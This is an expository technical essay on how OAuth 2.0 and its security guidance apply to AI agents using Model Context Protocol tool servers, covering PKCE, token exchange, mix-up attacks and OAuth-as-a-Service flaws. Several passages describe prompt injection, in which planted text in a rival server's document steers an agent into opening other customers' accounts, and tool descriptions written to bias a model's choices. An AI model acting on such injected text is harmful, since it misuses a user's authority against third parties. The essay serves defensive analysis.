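# Authorization for AI agents and tool servers: OAuth's trust assumptions and the proposed alternatives

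## How OAuth delegates access and whom it distrusts

OAuth is the standard way to let one program use another service on a person's behalf without giving that program the person's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published the version in use today, OAuth 2.0, in October 2012. AI applications now rely on it too, for example to let a model read a customer record or query a paid database. Engineers disagree about how well OAuth suits these applications, and much of the disagreement stems from its designers' assumptions about which parties might cheat and which already knew each other.

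### The password problem

Suppose a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. Before OAuth, she had to give the service her password for the site. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the core standard usually cited as RFC 6749, lists the problems with this. The printing service had to store the password, typically in readable form. It could access everything in her account, with no time limit. She could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program she had given it to. A break-in at any of those programs exposed the password and all the data it protected.

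OAuth instead gives the program its own credential, an access token, which is a string that stands for a particular set of permissions over a particular period. Hardt divides the work among four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here the woman with the photos. The client is the program that asks for access, here the printing service, which counts as the client even if it runs on a large server. The resource server holds the photos and accepts tokens. The authorization server signs the owner in, asks whether she agrees, and issues the token. One company may run both servers as a single system, or different organisations may run them, and one authorization server may issue tokens that several resource servers accept.

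### The authorization code flow

The client's developer first registers the program with the authorization server, giving details such as its name, its website and a redirect address where the server will send replies. The server gives the client a public identifier. A client that can keep a secret, such as one running on its developer's own server, also gets a credential to prove its identity and is called a confidential client. An app on a phone or laptop is called a public client because it can't keep a secret that ships in every copy, since anyone with a copy can extract it.

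OAuth has several ways of obtaining a token. The one that matters here is the authorization code flow:

1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with its identifier, the permissions it wants, its redirect address and a random value by which it can later match the reply to the request.
2. The authorization server signs the user in and asks her whether she grants the request.
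3. If she does, the server sends her browser back to the redirect address with a short-lived authorization code.
4. The client sends that code directly to the authorization server, bypassing the browser, and proves its identity if it has the means.
5. The server checks the code, the client and the redirect address, then returns an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.

From then on the client presents the access token with each request, and the resource server checks that the token is still valid and covers the request.

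At step 3, the server could have put the token in the browser's reply instead of a code. Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (RFC 6819), give two reasons for using a code. Browsers can leak a token because addresses end up in histories, log files and the headers sent to other sites. It is also much simpler to authenticate a client over a direct connection than through a browser. The code is of little use to a thief who doesn't act quickly, because it works only once and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes. If anyone presents it a second time, the server must refuse and should, where possible, cancel the tokens it has already issued for that code.

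A thief who redeems a stolen code before the client does can still get a token if the client is public, because a public client has no secret to show at step 4. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE, usually pronounced "pixy") prevents this by having the client create a new secret for every request. Before step 1, the client generates a long random string *v*, the verifier, and sends only its hash *c* = SHA-256(*v*), the challenge. At step 4 the client reveals *v*, and the authorization server hashes it and issues a token only if the result equals *c*. Someone who stole the code on its way through the browser does not have *v* and cannot feasibly compute it from *c*, so they cannot redeem the code. PKCE was first designed for apps on phones and computers. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 9700, January 2025) now requires it for all public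 clients, recommends it for confidential ones and requires every authorization server to support it.

### Scopes, lifetimes and who may hold a token

A scope is a named permission, such as reading contacts. The authorization server's operator defines the names. The client may request any scopes, but the server may grant fewer, in which case it must inform the client which scopes it granted.

Access tokens also expire. Hardt's sample response gives a lifetime of one hour, and Lodderstedt and colleagues suggested in 2013 that a few minutes might suit payments, while a token for reading contacts could stay valid for hours. When an access token expires, the client can present its refresh token to the authorization server and receive a new access token with the same or narrower scope, without the user being present. The client never sends the refresh token to a resource server, so a leak there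 exposes only the short-lived access token. The authorization server can also cut a client off by refusing the next refresh.

When a client holds a refresh token as well as a one-hour access token, its permission may last for months. The one-hour limit is how long the client can go before it must get a new access token from the authorization server.

A bearer token works for whoever holds it, including a thief. Hardt acknowledges that the core standard gives a resource server no way to check that the client presenting a token is the one it was issued to. Under the alternative, proof of possession, the caller must also show that it holds a secret key tied to the token, so a copy of the token alone is useless. The 2025 guidance recommends this, with the caveat that it fails if the attacker also gets the key, as happens when the client software is compromised.

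### Why the client ranks lowest

From the client's side, almost every step above withholds something. The client never sees the password, because the user types it into the authorization server's own page. It gets the permissions she approved and no others, and loses them when the token expires unless the server agrees to renew. It cannot have the code delivered to an address of its choosing, which defeats most programs that pose as some other client. (On a phone this check is weaker, since a malicious app may be able to claim the same local address as the genuine one.)

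OAuth's designers openly distrusted some clients. In the 2013 threat model, Lodderstedt and colleagues describe scopes and short token lifetimes as ways to limit clients that the user or the authorization server considers "less secure or trustworthy". A server that doubts whether a client can store a refresh token safely may refuse to issue one. Hardt says authorization servers should consider the client's identity when deciding how much of the requested access to grant, and should avoid approving repeat requests automatically unless they can tell that the request comes from the original client.

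Hardt made one exception, the "resource owner password credentials" grant, which let a client collect the user's password itself and exchange it for a token. This was allowed only if the user highly trusted the client, as with a component of the device's operating system. In 2025 Lodderstedt and colleagues prohibited the grant for all clients, even benign ones, because passwords can leak from more places if more programs handle them, and people who get used to typing a password into one program will type it into others.

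The user is a weak point in OAuth because even when the authorization server describes a request accurately, it depends on a person to judge it. According to the 2013 threat model, users often lack the expertise to understand the consequences of approving a request, and malicious software can trick them into approving almost anything. The threat model offers no solution for malicious apps that users insist on installing, "because none is known".

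### What everyone took for granted about the servers

OAuth treated servers with less suspicion, mostly because someone had chosen them in advance. The 2013 threat model covers only clients tied to a particular deployment, where the developer knows the resource servers' addresses and the available scopes while writing the program. It explicitly excludes clients without such ties, such as a mail program that could fetch contacts from any provider with a standard interface. Hardt observes that, without further standards for registration and discovery, clients must be "manually and specifically configured" for particular servers. He expected later work to fill that gap. In the meantime, a person read the photo site's documentation, decided it was the right site and typed in its address.

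That decision mattered a great deal because OAuth does not itself verify that an authorization server is genuine. It relies on HTTPS, and an HTTPS certificate shows only that the client has reached a given domain name. The developer had already decided whether to trust the domain's owner. The user was supposed to check the page carefully before entering her password.

The 2013 model allows for dishonest servers. It assumes that any two of the three parties may collude against the third, and gives the example of an attacker who controls both the client and the authorization server. It also describes resource servers, both counterfeit and legitimate, that collect tokens to use elsewhere. It assumes that resource servers never learn passwords, refresh tokens or client secrets. Its proposed defenses against stolen tokens include naming in each token the server it is for, known as the token's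 audience. Any other server should reject the token. The model also advises clients not to send tokens to unfamiliar resource servers, which is practical for a client that has a list of familiar ones.

OAuth at first assumed static relationships among clients and servers, but with wider adoption "this simple model dissolved", as Lodderstedt and colleagues put it in January 2025. The same mail client might now connect to many providers, with a user or administrator supplying the address long after the developer has finished the software. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore describe five types of attacker. The first runs any number of websites, clients, authorization servers and resource servers alongside the honest ones, and can lure users to them. The second also controls the network. The third and fourth can each read, but not alter, the messages that pass through the browser in one direction.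 The fifth obtains an access token, perhaps by breaking into a resource server or persuading the user to connect to a hostile one.

Anyone who argues that OAuth's designers never thought about hostile servers therefore has to account for this document. It considers letting authorization servers publish a list of safe destinations, which clients would check before sending a token anywhere. It rejects the idea because security research had found that a large portion of clients skip their checks or get them wrong, and because clients greatly outnumber servers, which makes servers the more practical place for security logic. The client is still the party the designers least want to rely on, though by 2025 this was as much because clients may be carelessly built as because they may be malicious.

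The threat model is still changing. The draft *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, July 2026) extends the advice again to cover threats discovered since the earlier documents.

The 2025 list defines the powers of all five attackers by what they can run, read or steal. None of them attacks by writing text that an honest client will fetch and then act on. This omission is reasonable for ordinary software, because a program that displays a customer record does not choose its next request based on the record's contents unless its programmer has made a mistake.

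### Agents and the Model Context Protocol

An agent is software in which an AI model reads text and chooses which actions to take, often without a person approving each one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, a draft submitted to the IETF's OAuth group, that agents split a broad instruction into many smaller steps, may run for days unsupervised, and often discover which permissions they need only partway through. They say OAuth primarily assumes that a user is present and approves a fixed set of scopes at the start.

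Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI applications find and call tool servers, meaning services that offer operations such as reading a customer record. MCP takes its authorization from OAuth, and Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, maps the parts. The application that runs the agent contains the MCP client, which is the OAuth client; a desktop assistant would be a public one. The tool server is the resource server, and checks tokens but does not issue them. The authorization server may be a separate system altogether, for example the one that already signs in a company's employees. The user is the resource owner. Dissanayaka, an identity architect at the software company WSO2, insists on keeping the user and the client apart: the agent's token is the user's authority on loan, and the agent has no claim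 to it beyond that. (MCP also permits agents that act on their own behalf, with no separate human owner.)

### A renewal brief

Suppose an account manager asks her assistant, an AI agent, to prepare a brief for a customer's contract renewal meeting. The assistant connects to two tool servers. One belongs to the vendor that stores her company's customer records. The other supplies market data and belongs to a rival of that vendor. The assistant needs a token for the customer-records server to open the customer's account, so the account manager gives it permission to read accounts on a consent screen.

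What she has in mind is quite specific. The token is not, assuming a read-only scope for accounts, an ordinary bearer token and a refresh token:

| | What she means to allow | What the scope and token allow |
|---|---|---|
| Records | One customer's account | Every account she can open herself |
| Duration | Today, until the brief is done | An hour at a time, renewable until it ends or someone revokes it |
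| Holder | Her assistant | Anyone who obtains the access token, until it expires |
| Purpose | Preparing this brief | Any purpose |
| Onward use | The data goes into the brief | No limit once the data has left the server |

Some of these gaps result from the vendor's configuration. The vendor defines the scopes and could offer one for each account. It could also issue a token that expires after twenty minutes, with no refresh token. The 2025 guidance recommends restricting tokens to particular resources and actions, and points to a newer OAuth extension that can describe them in more detail than a scope name can. Scale is part of the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a home with hundreds of devices, where a separate permission for everything would leave the owner with thousands of scopes to approve. A sales database would have the same problem.

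Purpose is harder to restrict. Chen and colleagues point out that a standard scope is either granted or not, and cannot limit volume or time of day. An agent also has no standard way to pass along the reason for its request so that the authorization server can show it to the user. Onward use is even harder to restrict, because the token governs requests to the customer-records server but not what the assistant does with the answers.

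Ordinary programs have held oversized tokens like this one for years. A reporting tool with permission to read every account had far more authority than any single report required, but most of the excess went unused because the developer had decided beforehand what the tool would do. An agent instead decides at each step how to use its authority. As Dissanayaka notes, OAuth records the user's consent once, when she grants access, and the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways she never expected.

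Other people can influence those later decisions through prompt injection, which is text placed in what a model reads in order to steer its actions. If such text in a document from the market-data server led the assistant to open other customers' accounts, the assistant would be a confused deputy, meaning a program led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Dissanayaka applies the term to servers that misuse a caller's authority, but here the deputy is the client. The token would be genuine and unexpired, with the right audience and a scope that covers all those accounts, so the customer-records server would have no reason under OAuth to refuse the request.

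## What changes when the client is an AI agent

OAuth's designers worried about dishonest and badly built clients, but they assumed that a client's developer had settled its behaviour before anyone used it. In an AI agent, a language model selects the program's actions while it runs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft by engineers from six companies, including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta, describes this process as a loop. The program sends the model the user's instruction and a description of the available tools. The model selects a tool, and the program calls it and sends back the result, which the model uses to make its next selection. The loop repeats until the model or the program's own logic ends the task.

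### Five assumptions about the client

The developer of an ordinary client knows which permissions to request because she knows what the program will do. In a draft, Chen and colleagues give an example where this isn't possible. On Monday, Alice asks her assistant to plan a Saturday picnic. It checks her calendar and the weather, then looks into nearby parks. It doesn't need permission to book a park and write to her calendar until Tuesday afternoon, and on Monday nobody knew which park it would be or what it would cost. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a client request a permission as specific as a $50 payment to a named recipient, but the client must know those details when it asks. Developers can get around this by requesting broad, long-lived permissions at the start, which Chen and colleagues consider a serious temptation. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026)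 adds that a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it, while an agent may come up with actions that nobody thought to list in a scope.

OAuth's designers also expected a person at the screen. Someone who has just clicked a button knows why a consent screen has appeared. Chen and colleagues write that OAuth "implicitly relies on the user's short-term memory" for this context. Alice's assistant does ask her on Tuesday, but the consent screen lists two permissions without mentioning a picnic, and she could reasonably take it for phishing. The 25 August 2026 version of their draft adds a worse case, in which an action falls within a permission the user has already granted. No screen appears, and the agent can take an irreversible step that no human has approved.

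Asking for approval more often can make users less careful about what they approve. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, gives the example of an analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will attract the most clicks. That instruction could lead to hundreds of calls within seconds, and an analyst who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them.

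Tasks also outlast the session in which they began. South describes an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee, getting hardware from one department and arranging benefits with another. The authority granted for such a task is hard to revoke. If Alice cancels the picnic, she should also be able to cancel every permission the assistant obtained for it, but OAuth's revocation standard works on one token at a time, and OAuth has no standard record of which tokens belong to the picnic.

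In the basic flow, one client calls one service. Chen and colleagues describe an insurance claim that passes through four agents. The first takes it in, the second verifies it, the third decides it and the last pays it. The bank can check the paying agent's token, but it has no standard way to verify that the customer's authority reached that agent through the other three.

OAuth's most important assumption was that a client's code determines what it does, so a user who approved a printing service was in effect approving its behaviour. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, points out that an agent's model can respond differently even to identical input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. An agent's instructions are also less precise. South contrasts a button click, which has one clear meaning, with a forwarded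 email thread from which the agent must work out what its user has authorized.

### An honest program that a stranger can steer

The measures an authorization server can take against an untrusted client, such as withholding a refresh token, all depend on the client's identity, but an agent's identity stays the same when its behaviour changes. The account manager's assistant may have an honest, competent maker and work properly until it opens a document that contains a stranger's instructions and follows them. Every cryptographic check still succeeds when this happens, which Otsuka and colleagues call puppeteering.

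Proof of possession also succeeds, because the right program holds the key. Kasselman and colleagues require developers to keep an agent's credentials away from the model, so that injected text cannot trick the model into disclosing them. But the surrounding program still attaches the agent's token to the calls the model selects, so an attacker who can influence those selections can use the token without stealing it.

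Suppose that while preparing the renewal brief, the assistant opens three accounts besides the customer's own. It may have done so because the account manager asked how the customer's price compares with what similar companies pay, or because an attacker planted instructions in a document from the market-data server. Either way, the customer-records server receives the same requests from the same client, with the same token and scope. A rule that checks only the token and the request must therefore treat the two cases the same way. Limiting the scope to the one customer would stop the attack, but it would also block the price comparison.

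The two cases differ only in what the model read beforehand, which the server never receives. The vendor could watch for other signs, such as an unusual number of accounts opened in an hour, but a diligent employee might open three accounts in an afternoon.

This is why an agent fits neither of the categories an authorization server might use for its clients, trusted and untrusted. If the vendor treats the assistant as trusted, anyone who can get it to read their text may be able to use its access. But if the vendor withholds the permission, the account manager doesn't get her brief.

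### Impersonation and delegation

Even if a server can't learn why an agent made a request, it could learn that an agent made it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues from January 2020, defines two ways for one party, A, to use the rights of another, B. In impersonation, A receives B's rights within some context, and the receiving server can't distinguish A from B there. The issuer can still limit the token's scope or lifetime, or even restrict it to a single use. In delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both A and B.

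The vendor may later investigate the three accounts. If the assistant impersonated the account manager, the vendor's log shows only her. Neither the vendor nor her employer can tell from the log whether she opened the accounts herself, so she may get the blame. If a faulty release of the assistant was responsible, nobody can search the log for everything else that release did.

The vendor also can't block the assistant without blocking her. Chen and colleagues give the example of Charlie, whose research agent downloads hundreds of papers from a database he subscribes to. The database service mistakes the traffic for an attack and temporarily locks his account, which cuts off both him and the agent. If the service could distinguish the two, it might have set a lower download limit for the agent without restricting Charlie.

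Agents that operate websites through a browser, as a person would, are the clearest case of impersonation. They bypass OAuth's controls altogether, and South considers their actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

Otsuka and colleagues go further and argue that OAuth itself pushes agents towards impersonation, because unmodified OAuth leaves developers to either replay the user's token or rely on broad static API keys, which are fixed secrets that a program presents like a password. They cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a company that sells API-management software, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. But companies use shared keys in place of OAuth, so the survey shows how they deploy agents and provides little evidence of what OAuth forces them to do.

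In the authorization code flow, the client also gets a token of its own. Kasselman and colleagues point out that a common signed format for access tokens already has one field for the user and another for the client, and they require resource servers to take both into account. This is a good answer to the claim that OAuth forces impersonation, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Hardt left the format of tokens open, so a server might be unable to identify the client, and one that can might still log only the user. The client field also identifies a piece of software without showing whether the account manager is operating it by hand or has left it to run by itself. Nor does it distinguish between copies of the software, and hundreds may be running at once under the same credential.

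Chen and colleagues find no standard field that marks a request as coming from an agent. They want one that the caller cannot set for itself, since an agent could otherwise pass as a person. The 2020 standard has an "actor" field for the party the user has delegated to, but McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications define no consistent way to use it across token types. Even a perfect record of the user and the agent would show only that the assistant opened three accounts on the account manager's behalf, not that a document from the market-data server had prompted it to.

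### How much of this is new

Otsuka and colleagues argue that OAuth rests on two structural assumptions, a synchronous consent event and a single hop of delegation from one client to one resource server, and that agents inherently violate both. They conclude that extending the identity systems built for humans will not be enough, and that engineers must design new ones from first principles.

South is more moderate. He thinks existing OAuth works well for an agent that acts while its user is present and stays within one organisation's systems, but falls short when agents run unattended, cross between organisations or serve several people at once. For example, an agent that answers questions in a shared chat channel using the finance chief's permissions may disclose salaries to everyone there. He also says that acting on a user's behalf is an old problem that has become urgent because there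 are now so many agents.

Background jobs and automation platforms, which run tasks across several services by rules their users set up, had already strained most of the five assumptions:

| Assumption | How older software departed from it | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the program's needs | Users of automation platforms connect services in combinations the developers never planned | The model picks the combination after the user has consented |
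| A person is present | Scheduled jobs run overnight | Nobody has settled beforehand what the program will do |
| The session is short | Refresh tokens keep access alive for months | Very little |
| One client calls one service | Servers call other servers on a user's behalf | The model may choose the next agent or service during the task |
| Code fixes behaviour | Some programs execute hostile input by mistake | Acting on what it reads is part of its job |

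The claim about synchronous consent is too broad. Hardt's 2012 standard includes a "client credentials" grant, which lets a program obtain a token with no user present, either on its own behalf or under an earlier arrangement. Several of Chen and colleagues' cases would work without AI. In one, a home hub turns on Bob's bedroom lights, sets the thermostat to 70°F and starts the coffee at seven every weekday. In another, a security system isolates an infected laptop and suspends its owner's account. Chen and colleagues consider refresh tokens well suited to the hub and client credentials suitable for the security system.

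A program can also request approval from a user who has left, through the user's phone, using Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation. Otsuka and colleagues describe CIBA themselves, so their claim is best read as being about the authorization code flow. They doubt that people could answer such requests as fast as agents would generate them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend CIBA for agents but concede that it fits poorly when an agent finds partway through a task that it needs approval, and that this may need further design work.

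The claim that OAuth supports only a single hop of delegation has a similar weakness. Jones and colleagues wrote partly for the case where a server must call a second server to fulfil a user's request. The first server can exchange the token it received for a new one, possibly with narrower permissions, and the actor field can represent a chain of such delegations. Chen and colleagues call this a foundational building block, but they object that a server at the end of the chain has no standard way to verify all of it. That is a real gap, though a smaller one than being unable to delegate twice.

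Kasselman and colleagues therefore treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs its own identity, and apply existing standards to it. Their case is persuasive for the first four rows of the table.

The fifth is harder to fit into older practice. When a website mistakenly runs a visitor's text as a database command, programmers know to fix the bug by keeping data separate from commands. An agent can't separate them as neatly, because its user wants it to act on what it reads. For example, if a market report mentions that the customer has just merged with another company, a good assistant will look up that company's account too.

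This also makes the older departures more dangerous. Bob may be out when his hub starts the coffee, but he chose the rule and knows what the hub will do. The account manager chose only a goal, so while she is away from her desk, the assistant's next step depends on the model and on whoever wrote the text it has just read.

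## What changes when one client uses many tool servers

The account manager's assistant connects to two tool servers run by competing vendors. When it used only the customer-records server, that server's vendor worried mainly about what the assistant might do with its access. Now the vendor also has to worry about its rival, which has no token for the customer records but can send text to the assistant that holds one.

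The account manager needs protection from the servers too. *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an "OAuth role reversal" on integration platforms, services such as Microsoft Power Automate and Amazon Alexa that operate many other apps for a user. Traditionally, a well-known company such as Google runs the authorization server, and strangers register clients with it. On an integration platform, the well-known company runs the client, and strangers register authorization servers by publishing apps in its marketplace. The authorization server controls OAuth's main ways of limiting an untrusted party, such as narrow scopes and short-lived tokens, but here it is the untrusted party.

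Marketplaces review apps before listing them, but an app's authorization server runs on its developer's own machines. Luo and colleagues point out that the server can therefore behave well during the review and misbehave later. Some platforms also let developers share an app by private link without review.

AI applications with large catalogues of tool servers are in a similar position. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) counts 856 third-party connectors (ready-made links to outside services) in ChatGPT's catalogue, and 32 from OpenAI.

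The table below shows who can harm whom. "Classic OAuth" means Hardt's 2012 standard and the 2013 threat model.

| Who causes the harm | Who suffers it | How | Does classic OAuth cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | User | Takes more data than she approved | Yes, through scopes, expiry and revocation |
| Client | Tool server | Requests something its token doesn't allow | Yes, the server checks the token |
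| Client | User of another client | Benefits from consent she gave the other client | Yes, if each client has its own registration |
| User | Another user of the same client | Gets her account linked to his | Partly; the client must be able to tell who is at the browser |
| Authorization server | User | Imitates a familiar sign-in page | Partly; HTTPS confirms the domain and people judge the rest |
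| Authorization server | Another authorization server and its users | Receives a code the other server issued | No |
| Tool server | User and rival tool server | Tries the user's token at the rival | Partly, if tokens name their audience |
| Tool server | User and client | Directs them to a dishonest authorization server | No, because the developer was supposed to choose it |
| Tool server | User and rival tool server | Supplies text that leads the agent to misuse the rival's tools | No |
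| Tool server | Rival tool server | Describes its own tools so that the model prefers them | No |

The last two rows involve different kinds of competition. The customer-records vendor and the market-data supplier are business rivals, but the assistant needs both for the renewal brief and never has to choose. The danger is that one will use the assistant to access the other's data or spoil its results.

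If the company connects a second market-data server, and both servers offer a tool for looking up a firm's finances, the model chooses between them partly on the basis of descriptions their operators wrote. An operator that exaggerates may get more of the calls, along with whatever the assistant reveals in its queries. The account manager may end up with worse data or a larger bill. OAuth can keep the two servers' tokens separate, but it can't determine which server the assistant should call, because she authorized it to use both.

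### Confusing two authorization servers

A client that works with several authorization servers has to keep track of which one it is using during each sign-in. In the mix-up attack, a malicious authorization server causes the client to lose track. The user starts connecting an account at the malicious server, which redirects her browser to an honest server where she also has an account. The honest server issues an authorization code, perhaps without prompting her if she has approved this client before. The client still has the malicious server recorded as the one in use, so it sends the code there.

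This attack exploits the client's assumption that the same server began and finished the sign-in. The honest server behaved correctly, since it sent the code to a registered client at its registered address. PKCE doesn't help, because the challenge that protects the code passed through the dishonest server first.

Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016), in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, found the mix-up attack while trying to prove OAuth secure. Their mathematical model represented browsers and web servers in detail and allowed clients, authorization servers and browsers to be dishonest. They found four attacks, confirmed them all on real implementations, and traced the mix-up to a logical flaw in OAuth itself. After adding fixes to the model, they completed the proof, which assumes that implementers also follow the recommended practices.

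The mix-up attack requires one of the client's authorization servers to be malicious, so for years it seemed impractical. Luo and colleagues observe that nobody expects Spotify to offer sign-in through an attacker's server. A marketplace removes this obstacle because an attacker can publish an app there that uses an authorization server the attacker controls.

The study covered 18 popular platforms with open marketplaces: six for workflow automation, six voice assistants, four smart-home systems and two language-model platforms with plugins. On 11 of them, a malicious app could take over a user's account at another app. On another five, an attacker could link his own account to the victim's platform account and collect what the platform sent there. Nine of the 16 attacks took a single click. The worst was on Power Automate, where one click could expose the victim's Outlook email and other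 Microsoft services. That flaw received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

Luo and colleagues informed all 16 platforms. They report that 11 confirmed the problem and nine patched it, six robustly and three only by adding a consent screen. These results are strong evidence that large, well-funded clients get this wrong. They are weaker evidence about AI applications in particular, because the sample included only two language-model platforms.

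### A tool server that names its own authorization server

An MCP client has no built-in record of where to get a token for a tool server it hasn't used before. An OAuth extension called Protected Resource Metadata lets the tool server answer the client's first request with a link to a document that names the authorization server to use. The tool server's response then determines which authorization server the client uses, which the developer used to decide.

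But the document comes from the tool server, which may be dishonest. Suppose the market-data supplier names an authorization server that it secretly controls. The assistant would send the account manager's browser there, and the page might imitate her company's sign-in page to collect her password, or redirect her to the customer-records vendor's genuine authorization server to start a mix-up attack. Both attacks exploit the client's reliance on a tool server to tell it which authorization server to use.

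HTTPS would not reveal the problem, because it only confirms that the document came from the market-data supplier's domain, which it did. The extension also requires the document to describe a resource at the same domain. This stops the supplier from posing as the vendor's tool server, but the supplier can still name any authorization server. The client can't reject every authorization server on another domain, because legitimate tool servers often rely on one that somebody else runs, such as a company's employee sign-in system. Two proposed solutions are signed metadata and federations, whose members vouch for one another.

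Authorization servers publish metadata too, and a malicious one can publish false metadata. Würtele and colleagues describe audience injection, an attack on clients that prove their identity with a signed statement instead of a shared secret. The statement names the server it is for, often by the address where that server issues tokens. A malicious authorization server can list a legitimate server's address as its own. The client then signs a statement that is valid at the legitimate server and sends it to the malicious one, whose operator can use it to impersonate the client.

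Proof of possession doesn't protect the tokens in this case, because the attacker poses as the client from the start and can tie new tokens to his own key. The attack requires, among other things, that the client use the same identifier and key pair at both authorization servers. A client that creates a new key for each authorization server is safe.

### OAuth-as-a-Service

A company that builds an agent has to obtain, store and refresh a separate token for every user and every tool. Platforms for building agents increasingly offer to do this for their customers. Luo, Wang and colleagues call this service OAuth-as-a-Service in *Back to the Future*, a study they presented at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2025.

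The platform runs a token manager, which guides users through the authorization flow and stores the tokens. For each combination of user, agent and tool, it creates a record called a connection. The agent stores only the connection's identifier, which isn't secret, and identifies itself to the token manager with an API key. When the agent needs to read a file, the token manager either gives it the token or forwards the agent's request with the token attached.

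This arrangement spares developers from writing code that is easy to get wrong, and an agent whose requests go through the token manager never holds a token that it could leak.

Hardt's standard treats the client as a single party. An ordinary client can identify the user who started the flow, receives the code and stores the token, so it can check that the user, code and token belong together. Under OAuth-as-a-Service, the agent can identify its user, but the code goes to the token manager. The token manager can't identify who is signed in to the agent, because that session belongs to a different website.

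The OAuth standards don't cover splitting the client's role in this way, as Luo and colleagues point out, so each platform has invented its own way for the two halves to communicate. An older design, brokered OAuth, uses OAuth twice, between the agent and the broker and between the broker and the tool. The agent then remains an ordinary client, but its developer has to do the usual work of implementing one.

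The same split can occur in MCP when one tool server sits in front of several services and keeps their tokens. Arcade, which runs a platform for connecting agents to tools, drafted an addition to MCP for this case. It revised the draft after Luo and colleagues warned that one user might complete an authorization that another had started.

### Attacks across users, agents and tools

Luo and colleagues found 16 vulnerabilities in services from seven vendors, a count that lists two Microsoft services separately. Each could let an attacker take over a user's account at a tool without her explicit consent:

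| Vulnerability | Attacker and target | Cases | Fixed by the time of the talk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session fixation | One user against another user of the same agent | 5 | 2, with 1 more in progress | Check that the user who starts the flow also finishes it |
| Open redirect | One user against another user of the same agent | 2 | 2 | Accept only the exact return address |
| Client ID confusion | One agent against another | 3 | 1 | Give each agent its own client identifier |
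| Cross-agent account takeover | A malicious agent and its tool against another agent's tool | 6 | 3 | Give each tool in each agent its own redirect address and check it |

In session fixation, a dishonest user starts linking a Dropbox account to his own profile at an agent, then sends someone else the link to finish the request. If she follows it, she may see a genuine Dropbox consent screen, or no screen if she has approved the agent before. His profile then gets access to her files. PKCE doesn't detect this either, because the victim completes the entire exchange herself.

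To prevent it, the token manager can send the browser back to the agent's website, which can report who is signed in. That is harder if the user talks to the agent in Slack or Telegram, because a browser can reopen the app but can't easily return to the agent inside it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, instead has the user copy a PIN into the chat. An extra consent screen is easier to add but gives weaker protection.

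The two open-redirect cases show that this remedy can create a vulnerability of its own. Microsoft had warned about session fixation in 2018, and its credential service already protected against it by redirecting the browser to a second address. But an attacker could change that address and receive the victim's code. Microsoft has fixed both vulnerabilities.

Client ID confusion occurs when a platform registers once with a tool such as Dropbox and uses the same identifier for every agent. Dropbox can't tell the agents apart, so after a user approves one agent, Dropbox may approve another without asking her. This undermines one of classic OAuth's strengths, the separate registration of each client.

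Cross-agent account takeover applies the mix-up attack to this arrangement. On an ordinary integration platform, the attacker must first get a malicious app to the victim, usually through the marketplace. On an agent platform, the attacker can open a developer account, build an agent and give it a malicious tool that collects codes meant for tools in other people's agents. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this against a Copilot Studio agent restricted to members of its owner's organisation. After a member clicked one link, the attacker could sign in as that person and reach the data and tools the agent offered. Microsoft has since fixed this too.

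By the time of the talk, vendors had fixed eight of the 16 cases and were working on one, which left seven open. The results don't show how common the problems are, because the study lists only services with at least one vulnerability.

In a follow-up, *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 40 vendors vulnerable to session fixation, including makers of ordinary apps. They also built a scanner for Android apps and tested it on 27 that link to users' outside accounts. It caught 20 of the 23 vulnerable apps, with no false alarms. Session fixation can therefore affect non-AI apps too, because it can arise wherever one system identifies the user and another completes the authorization.

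The threats between agents occur only with shared token managers, and the follow-up found them at eight providers. One was Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, which used a single redirect address for all its customers and their tools. Amazon has since given each tool its own address and added a check that the same user starts and finishes the flow.

### The update to OAuth's security guidance

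Luo's team contacted the IETF's OAuth group in December 2024. *Updating the Security BCP*, by Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, reports that the group responded at a meeting in March 2025 by asking for "a small focused doc" and urging speed. Luo and a colleague wrote the document with researchers from the University of Stuttgart, who had discovered audience injection. The first version appeared in June 2025, and the group had adopted it by December.

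The draft treats account takeover between tools as a more general form of the mix-up attack. A client may confuse two tools, or two customers of the same token manager, even when it hasn't confused two authorization servers. Würtele and colleagues therefore require the client to use a separate redirect address for each combination it needs to keep apart. The client must record which combination the user chose, check that the reply arrives at that combination's address, and stop if it doesn't. The July version adds a warning that separate addresses don't help a client that skips this check.

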